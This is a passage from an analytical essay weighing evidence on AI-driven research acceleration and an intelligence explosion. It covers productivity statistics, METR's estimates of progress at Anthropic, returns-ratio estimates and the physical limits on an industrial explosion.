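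US output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. But a separate measure from the San Francisco Federal Reserve, which adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

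CSIS attributes the acceleration in productivity to employers who had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their workforces shrink. Output per hour rises when hours fall, even if nobody adopts a new technology. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output accelerated to about 5% a year. CSIS also compared industries using six measures of their exposure to AI, and none predicted where productivity had accelerated. That comparison stops in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the much more capable systems that arrived later.

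In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that uses evidence up to about June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. But they expect large and lasting effects later, and cite the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of how AI already seems to be speeding up research. So AI can do extraordinary intellectual work while having little effect on the national accounts.

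That combination fits gradual change well, but it doesn't rule out a singularity. If the first large effects appear inside AI companies, national statistics will be among the last places to show them.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He takes the hypothesis to mean that self-improving machines would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. Thorstad thinks that predicting acceleration through many successive doublings requires strong evidence, because it would be much more surprising than a few years of acceleration. He thinks Good, Chalmers and Bostrom have not supplied that evidence.

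He gives several reasons to expect acceleration to stop. Good ideas get harder to find, some step in the process will hold up the rest, and chips and energy supplies have physical limits. He also argues that exponential improvements in hardware have often produced only linear improvements in what computers can do, as in chess, though whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it.

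Thorstad's best evidence comes from Moore's Law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the law's doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad argues against Bostrom that hardware improved quickly because people put in ever more design effort, so its past speed doesn't show that improvement is easy.

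This is a good argument against simply extending the curve, but a weaker one against a feedback loop. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the product. In the equations for an intelligence explosion, that is a returns ratio of about 5, and anything above 1 is enough for a runaway if the product does the research, even though ideas are getting much harder to find.

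The calculation probably overstates the returns to chip research, because it credits researchers with all the progress and ignores their better tools and more expensive factories. Transistors also cannot design new chips without capable software. But the calculation shows that Thorstad's argument works only if returns diminish quickly enough, and nobody has measured that rate well for AI.

Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger, at least against a confident forecast. Anyone who predicts that an explosion will happen has to show that the returns stay high through many doublings, and a few years of data can't establish that. The claim that an explosion might happen, and that people should prepare for it, requires much less evidence.

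### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They separate several steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as a large language model, and developers turn it into useful products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use one. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which depends on changes in organisations, habits and laws.

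Each step has its own speed. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and people will insist on testing. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will keep control of how the technology spreads, not that it is unimportant.

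Kapoor extended the argument to AI research in September 2025 with two sketches, which Toner, Beers and colleagues adapted in *When AI Builds AI* (2026), their report on an expert workshop. One uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that says speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up most of the time. For example, AI might write code and run experiments while people still have to devise new research programmes. The other shows research as an expanding pie. Each time AI takes over some tasks, further progress turns out to need new kinds of work that only people can do.

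Slow adoption of AI elsewhere doesn't limit work inside AI laboratories. A company that wants its model to help build the next one needs no customers and almost no changes at other organisations, and its staff know the model's strengths better than anyone else. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few effects on the outside world until the resulting systems start operating there.

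Gradualists answer that those systems would still have to learn how the outside world works. An AI company has plenty of data about AI research but much less about running a hospital or a mine, and in many fields even the best experts have to learn by trial and error. Some of the workshop's participants thought that an AI able to automate AI research would obviously be good at other things too, while others expected each new field to need its own costly data. If the second group is right, society would have more time to respond.

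Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their dispute with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. In a joint article in late 2025, both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely that is.

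### A gentle singularity

Some people expect both superintelligence and gradual change. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote in June 2025 that the takeoff had already started, but that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He expected people to find each new wonder routine and then take it for granted. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but follows one smooth curve.

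That is a fair description of how exponential growth looks to someone living through it. But Altman also imagined robots that build more robots and data centres that help build more data centres, and said the pace would then be quite different. So his claim that the change will be gentle is mainly about how well people adapt, and they might adapt less well if the growth rate itself kept rising. By December 2026, when Altman was asking for shared limits on recursive self-improvement, he no longer seemed confident that the change would stay gentle by itself.

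The policy writer Dean Ball describes a less comfortable kind of gradualism in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He thinks automated research could greatly speed up AI while most of the public sees more of the same, just as a bystander may notice little difference between a car passing at 200 miles an hour and one passing at 300. He calls this possibility a "normal exponentially self-improving technology".

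How much automating research would speed up progress depends on how many improvements are left to find. Ball starts from an estimate by Amodei that human researchers make each laboratory's use of computing power about four times as efficient every year. With ten times as many researchers, all of them automated, the yearly gain might be fortyfold, but Ball thinks this unlikely. It might instead be eightfold, or 4.8-fold if people were already finding most of the available improvements.

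Ball also gives the bearish argument that each tenfold increase in computing power may add only one more "nine" of reliability, taking a system from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. These gains diminish for a user who cares about single answers, but not for one who cares about long jobs that a single error would ruin. A system that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of about 7 steps. At 99% it has the same chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690.

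### What would change each side's mind

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence often fails to settle the debate, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. When an AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, gradualists see a bottleneck, while people who expect an explosion blame poor software tools that engineers will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect an explosion see progress toward AI that improves itself, while gradualists think AI is finishing the easy tasks before progress stalls.

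Still, some observations would be hard to reconcile with gradual change. By Nordhaus's tests, gradualists should reconsider if productivity growth keeps rising and capital's share of income grows rapidly. CSIS would look for the largest gains in the industries that use AI most, with output accelerating as it did in the 1990s. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the decisive evidence would be machines taking over the last few essential tasks, because growth explodes at that point.

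An explosion would look less likely if researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, which Toner and colleagues list among the indicators to watch. It would also look less likely if AI does most of the research and progress still doesn't speed up. Forecasts of economic growth for 2040 are far enough apart to test. If growth is still close to 2% a year by then, the prediction of at least 30% will have failed badly, and if growth is 30%, Jones's fastest scenario will have failed badly too.

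The workshop's participants also wanted to know how much data an AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job, and whether practice in simulation can replace trial and error in the real world. Those measurements could come much sooner than 2040. If AI systems learn new jobs from a few examples, automating a laboratory could soon change the world outside it, even if firms there have hardly begun to use AI.

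## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster than it used to. A laboratory can hand most of its work to machines and still have to wait for training runs, scarce chips or people to decide what to try. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the laboratory may need all the extra help just to keep making progress at its old pace.

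A speed-up would also be a much weaker result than an intelligence explosion. AI could double the pace of research once, as a good new tool might, without increasing it further. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement brings the next one sooner, which in the standard model requires a returns ratio, r, above 1.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic told investors that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September" (October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on which work those models classify as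 led by Claude.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to infer from Anthropic's code figures how much more productive its researchers have become. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. If AI makes coding instant, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other work, so the amount of code at most doubles. A 45-fold increase would require the other work to have taken only about 2% of the day. Otherwise, either AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the new code is worth less than the old. One reader of Kwa's post leaned towards the second explanation, suggesting that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept the model.

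OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures agent time instead of code. It reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, summed across all agents working in parallel. Six hours in which an agent makes no progress count as much as six hours spent fixing a serious bug. Li and colleagues point out that such figures measure neither effective research labour nor r.

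OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and that alone would let people run more experiments. Falling attendance at office hours may be better evidence that agents help. Several teams used to hold these sessions for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

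People still provided most of the direction. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published a second set of measurements in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). People who believe in bottlenecks would expect such uneven results, at least for now.

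### Whether models are improving faster

METR came closest to measuring the pace of progress from outside. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

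The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| METR's estimate | New pace compared with the old |
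|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR had two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later jump, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

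Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a pace that rose from 1 to 2 would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. That effect is large, but much smaller than a 45-fold increase in code.

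Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though this wasn't clear from the document it published in August, which said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning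 threshold.

Surveys of staff haven't settled whether AI research is already speeding itself up. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the staff survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

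A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the company while Hassabis chairs it, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International covered the interview in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026). Both statements could be true. Progress might have slowed without AI's help, and a company can release models more often without improving them more each year. Still, a measured index is better evidence than an executive's remark, so the October finding should count for more until Google DeepMind publishes newer figures.

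Even if AI progress has accelerated, AI doing research need not be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both areas, which suit reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) because computers can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test of unfamiliar machine-learning problems, showed no similar acceleration, though there was too little data to rule one out.

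### How long a task AI can finish

METR also tracks time horizons. A system with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons had reached about an hour in March 2025. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

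*Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists earlier values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. Going by the models' release dates, the value doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every four months between o1 and GPT-5.2. Most of the acceleration therefore came with reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it came before agents were doing much of the research. The doubling time seems to have changed little since then.

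That comparison is rough, partly because METR has had to change its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Such tasks provide little information about a system that can handle days of work.

Time horizons look much shorter in figures from inside OpenAI and Google than in extrapolations from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours also implies a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, not 27.

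Some of this gap may come from how people count, since a researcher who steps in early never finds out whether the agent would have recovered by itself. But everyday research is full of vague instructions and half-working systems, and a benchmark with a clear goal leaves most of that out.

### Engineering, ideas and proofs

Clark's argument that AI can automate much of its own development relies on tests of the separate skills involved.

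| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench) | 2% in late 2023 | 93.9% in spring 2026 |
| Reproducing published research (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% in September 2024 | 95.5% in December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% in October 2024 | 64.4% in February 2026 |
| Speeding up a small training program | 2.9 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 |

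On the last task, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. AI was weaker at improving other models. In PostTrainBench, agents train small open models to do better on a benchmark. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while the versions that companies' own researchers had trained scored 51%.

Clark thought most AI research was engineering, in which researchers make a working system bigger, fix what breaks and repeat. He didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he expected it to be able to improve itself without them, though more slowly.

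Agents have done less well at producing a whole piece of research. In a 2026 experiment, agents with days to work and large budgets wrote research papers, and reviewers rejected them. Reviewers at the leading AI conferences reject most human papers too, so this doesn't show that the agents were far behind. But it is a reason not to assume that an agent that scores well on separate research skills can do a researcher's whole job.

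Recent results in mathematics have weakened doubts about AI's originality. In May, Clark cited a team that had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The team got 13 solutions and found one of them interesting. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Li and colleagues recount that OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

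These proofs show that AI can find ideas that generations of experts missed, which removes one common reason for thinking it could never do original AI research. But mathematical ideas are unusually easy to test. A proof checker can tell whether a formal proof is correct, so a system can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Testing a new way to train a model requires an experiment, which takes time and chips, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The AI systems also worked on problems that mathematicians had already chosen.

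Some parts of AI research produce results that are easy to check. For example, it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, and AI has improved enormously at speeding up programs. Even in mathematics, though, AI can produce results faster than they are checked. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

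People in the field have disagreed about where this leads. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see more of the evidence but also have a greater stake in the idea. The interviews predate nearly all the measurements from 2026, so they are mainly useful as a record of what experts expected. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use, in which case the public would learn about any acceleration late.

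### Estimates of the returns ratio

None of these measurements gives a value for r. In principle, researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the research, by comparing how many times software has doubled in quality with how many times total research effort has doubled. Forethought collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI, for several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
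| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for computer vision is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is little more than a guess. Forethought divided the typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by the yearly growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

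Forethought's best guess for r in AI software was between 1 and 4. It raised the estimates because they leave out new capabilities and the improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, either of which might double r. The computer vision figures also measure how efficiently people can train a system, while the feedback loop depends on how efficiently they can run it. This difference may not matter much, because the two improved at almost the same rate in OpenAI's data on image recognition.

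Chan, Winter and colleagues' value of 1.39 isn't independent support, because it comes from Ho and Whitfill, who had used much the same method as the computer vision study. Both estimates relied on counts of authors or papers, which miss ideas that cross between fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that allows for the growth of computing power over the same years, using OpenAI data for 2022 to 2025. They assumed that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort, which is roughly its share of research spending. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff grew 2.3-fold, and software became three times as efficient each year. Their formula gives an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

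Even that assumes computing power for experiments keeps growing as fast as the AI workforce. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power stays fixed and only the remaining third of the effort can grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides every estimate of r by three, so OpenAI's 0.96 falls to about 0.3, and 1.39 to about 0.46.

This correction could be too large. Spending shares measure how much computing power matters only if markets are competitive. OpenAI also borrows ideas from outside researchers, whose numbers and computing power have probably grown more slowly than its own, and including them would raise r. The correction could also be too small. If each new idea needed a fixed amount of computing power, the feedback would die out whatever r was. That seems too pessimistic, since the amount of computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without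 computing power or researchers becoming a hard limit.

An r below 1 wouldn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling after full automation takes three days. Progress would keep slowing, but the first year would still produce about five years' worth at the pace of early 2025, and the second about a year and a half's worth.

### What would settle the question

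Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers computing budgets of random sizes and measuring how much progress each of them makes. If people with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well, computing power would be a weak bottleneck and the higher estimates of r would be more believable. They also propose testing whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If the methods usually do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small experiments.

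A leading company rarely has spare chips, so such experiments usually take computing power from other work. When new security rules cut the computing power OpenAI gave its Astra models by 59% in one week of August, about 85% of that computing power went to other models.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, how much computing power each activity uses and how research spending is split between machines and people. They also propose randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI. Existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and barely test the ability to choose which ideas to pursue, so a company's AI could score very well on them long before it could replace the company's researchers.

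To measure the pace of progress itself, companies would need to calculate a shared capability index in the same way, include tasks whose answers are hard to check, and publish the index alongside their computing power and headcount. If Anthropic's pace settled at twice the old one, AI would have turned out to be a very good research tool. If it kept rising, to four and then eight times the old pace, while computing power grew no faster than before, the increase would be hard to explain without a feedback loop. One year of data from one company is consistent with either outcome.

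## How long from superhuman AI to technological maturity

Even if research inside AI companies does begin to rapidly accelerate itself, it would produce very capable AIs in a world where people had already built most of the other technology. Technological maturity, when a civilisation can do nearly everything physically feasible, would still be some time away. Anyone who uses "singularity" for both the arrival of these AIs and technological maturity assumes, usually without saying so, that the time between them is short.

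A society of fast-working superintelligences might meet Bostrom's definition of technological maturity almost at once, before it had built anything, so it is more useful to ask when the technologies would exist.

### Estimates from days to centuries

Vinge expected a short interval, with upheaval perhaps within days and even the most distant-seeming technologies probably within a century.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dealt mainly with the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. He distinguished fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries) transitions, and expected the transition to be explosive if it happened at all. In a 2015 talk, he described the period from superintelligence to technological maturity as a "telescoping of the future", in which a superintelligence might quite rapidly develop cures for ageing, space settlement and other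 things that people would eventually have developed themselves.

Kurzweil's figures imply a longer interval, from 2045 to well beyond 2099. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades to pass between an invention and its full effects, and that delay would apply again to whatever AI invents.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate for part of the path to technological maturity. It argues that once AI systems together match the world's human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably take less than ten years.

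Their model uses Jones's equation for how researchers produce ideas, with values for the whole economy. Doubling research effort makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the level of technology makes each further percentage gain about five times as hard. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average rate over the past century, technology improves by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a hundred years.

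To fit that century into a decade, research effort has to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily exceeds this. They assume that training runs stop getting larger and that AI research produces no runaway feedback, but that each year software becomes 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in ten years, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

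By their measure, that would make technology about 50 times as productive. Nobody knows whether this is most of the way to maturity or a small part of it.

### Work that keeps its old pace

Researchers have to run experiments and build things as well as think, but the basic model includes only the thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up.

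| Thinking becomes faster by | The project takes | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 years | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.009 years | 9.9 times |
| no limit | 1 year | 10 times |

If 10% of the work continues at its old pace, overall progress can't be more than ten times faster, however intelligent the machines become. A century of progress would then take at least a decade. If people working alone would have needed ten thousand years to reach technological maturity, superhuman AI would still need at least a thousand.

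MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of this problem that they credit to Phil Trammell. Extra researchers first take on the work they can do in parallel, until almost all that remains is experiments that must run in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. If the increase builds up steadily over ten years, progress averages about seven times its old pace, so the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find.

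Their main answer is that abundant AI reasoning can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. AI systems could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the remaining experiments. They estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in one year what would have taken 80 years with laboratory methods. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and in a field without such data, someone has to collect it first.

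They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of it even if medicine stood still. That is a fair defence of their forecast, but it doesn't apply to technological maturity, which requires nearly every important capability and so would arrive only when the slowest important field had matured.

Medicine could well be that field. Nobody can directly confirm that a treatment keeps people healthy for thirty extra years until thirty years have passed, although indirect signs might persuade people much sooner. Institutions also cause delays. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires them to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

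A society could change these rules, but it would have to decide to. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. In their version, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a response to the Soviet ultimatum. People who expected such a pace might reasonably prefer to slow it down.

### The industrial explosion

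Inventions also have to be manufactured. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. The time from superhuman AI to technological maturity therefore depends heavily on how soon the AI has robots to work with and how fast robots and factories can build more of themselves.

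MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. In a simple example, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and devote three quarters of their capacity to this, which doubles their number about every two and a half years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a faster growth rate from US government tables of how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaced human workers with robots and chips in the model, then used a method of von Neumann's to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. The model's output doubles about once a year, or every 20 months if people consume half of it.

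The calculation uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new inventions. Its economy grows faster because it can reinvest more of its output. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

Growth would be slower at the start because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not many of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. He considers delays in adopting AI negligible compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That may be right for the date of an industrial explosion, but a few years matter much more to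 the interval, because it starts when AGI arrives.

Binder also thinks a few jobs that machines can't do would cause little delay, because displaced workers could move to them. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But moving workers wouldn't shorten an experiment that takes a year.

New production methods could raise the limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months for an economy that builds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and uses the best methods from earlier decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how quickly an energy system could produce enough energy to copy itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to do this, largely because manufacturers make them strong enough to last for decades. Panels designed to last one year, with their storage and power lines, might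 take about ten days. With factories and transit time for materials included, the energy system could double in ten days to a month.

That figure is a limit on energy supply, and the rest of the economy might well grow more slowly, since chips and robots have much longer supply chains. But doubling times this different lead to very different intervals. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times the energy people now capture, and solar power in space a billion times more than that. The table shows how long constant growth would take to reach each level.

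| Energy use doubles every | Solar limit on Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 270 years | 970 years |
| 1 year | 12 years | 41 years |
| 6 months | 6 years | 21 years |
| 2 weeks | 5 months | 19 months |

A technologically mature civilisation can be small, so it wouldn't have to capture all of the Sun's energy. But it would probably need a much larger industry than today's to build the instruments and prototypes that the last inventions require.

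An industrial explosion should also be easier to see coming than a software one. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes following each dollar spent on a product down the supply chain to measure what share goes to labour and what share to machines and other capital. As an industry approached production without people, the labour share would fall towards zero.

### How far away the physical limits are

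Some technologies are already close to their limits, though computing has far more room to improve. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and decades of engineering have barely changed that.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a small amount of heat, which limits how efficient computers can be. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, so efficiency could rise roughly three-million-fold. Chips of the present kind can probably improve only about 200-fold, so most of that gain would need a different technology.

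The practical ceiling may be lower. Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, points out that Landauer's bound assumes infinitely slow operations, whereas a useful computer has to finish its work in a limited time. The ceiling could also be higher, because the bound applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computers, which would keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy.

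Seth Lloyd's limit of 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer is far more distant. A one-kilogram chip using a kilowatt at 2025 efficiency would perform 10¹⁶. Quantum mechanics caps the number of steps a system can take each second in proportion to its energy, and Lloyd counted all the energy in the kilogram, as given by E = mc². His machine would be a ball of plasma at around a billion degrees, so his figure shows what physics hasn't ruled out but is little help in estimating what anyone could build.

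The room for improvement in software is harder to estimate, because no physical law gives the efficiency of the best possible learning algorithm. Forethought compared AI with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. It guessed that GPT-6, then unreleased, would need 10²⁹ operations to train. If the two were equally capable, the brain would be 100,000 times as efficient. Forethought then multiplied this figure by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best algorithms. The resulting range is 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

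| Source of improvement | Possible gain over 2025 |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² |
| Chip efficiency, up to Landauer's bound | 10⁶ |
| Number of chips, using solar power on Earth | 10⁵ |
| Number of chips, using the Sun's whole output | 10¹⁴ |

These gains multiply, so the total gain is about 10²³ on Earth and 10³² with the whole Sun. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the software figure is the weakest part. It ranges from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, a factor of a million.

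### Near and distant ceilings

An intelligence explosion might stop long before any of these limits. Ord notes that it could stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it, and that different explosions could end at different levels. A forecast of an intelligence explosion is therefore incomplete without an estimate of where it would stop.

In the worked example from Chan, Winter and colleagues, software goes from a thousand times its starting efficiency to a trillion times in about five weeks. Two forecasters could therefore agree to within about five weeks on when the explosion ends and still differ by a factor of a billion on how efficient software becomes.

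MacAskill and Moorhouse compared two OpenAI models by effective training compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. They found that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times as much as GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about law and science. A thousandfold gain would be roughly half of another such step, and a trillionfold gain would be at least two. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think there is about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Progress that fast could still stop at a fairly near limit.

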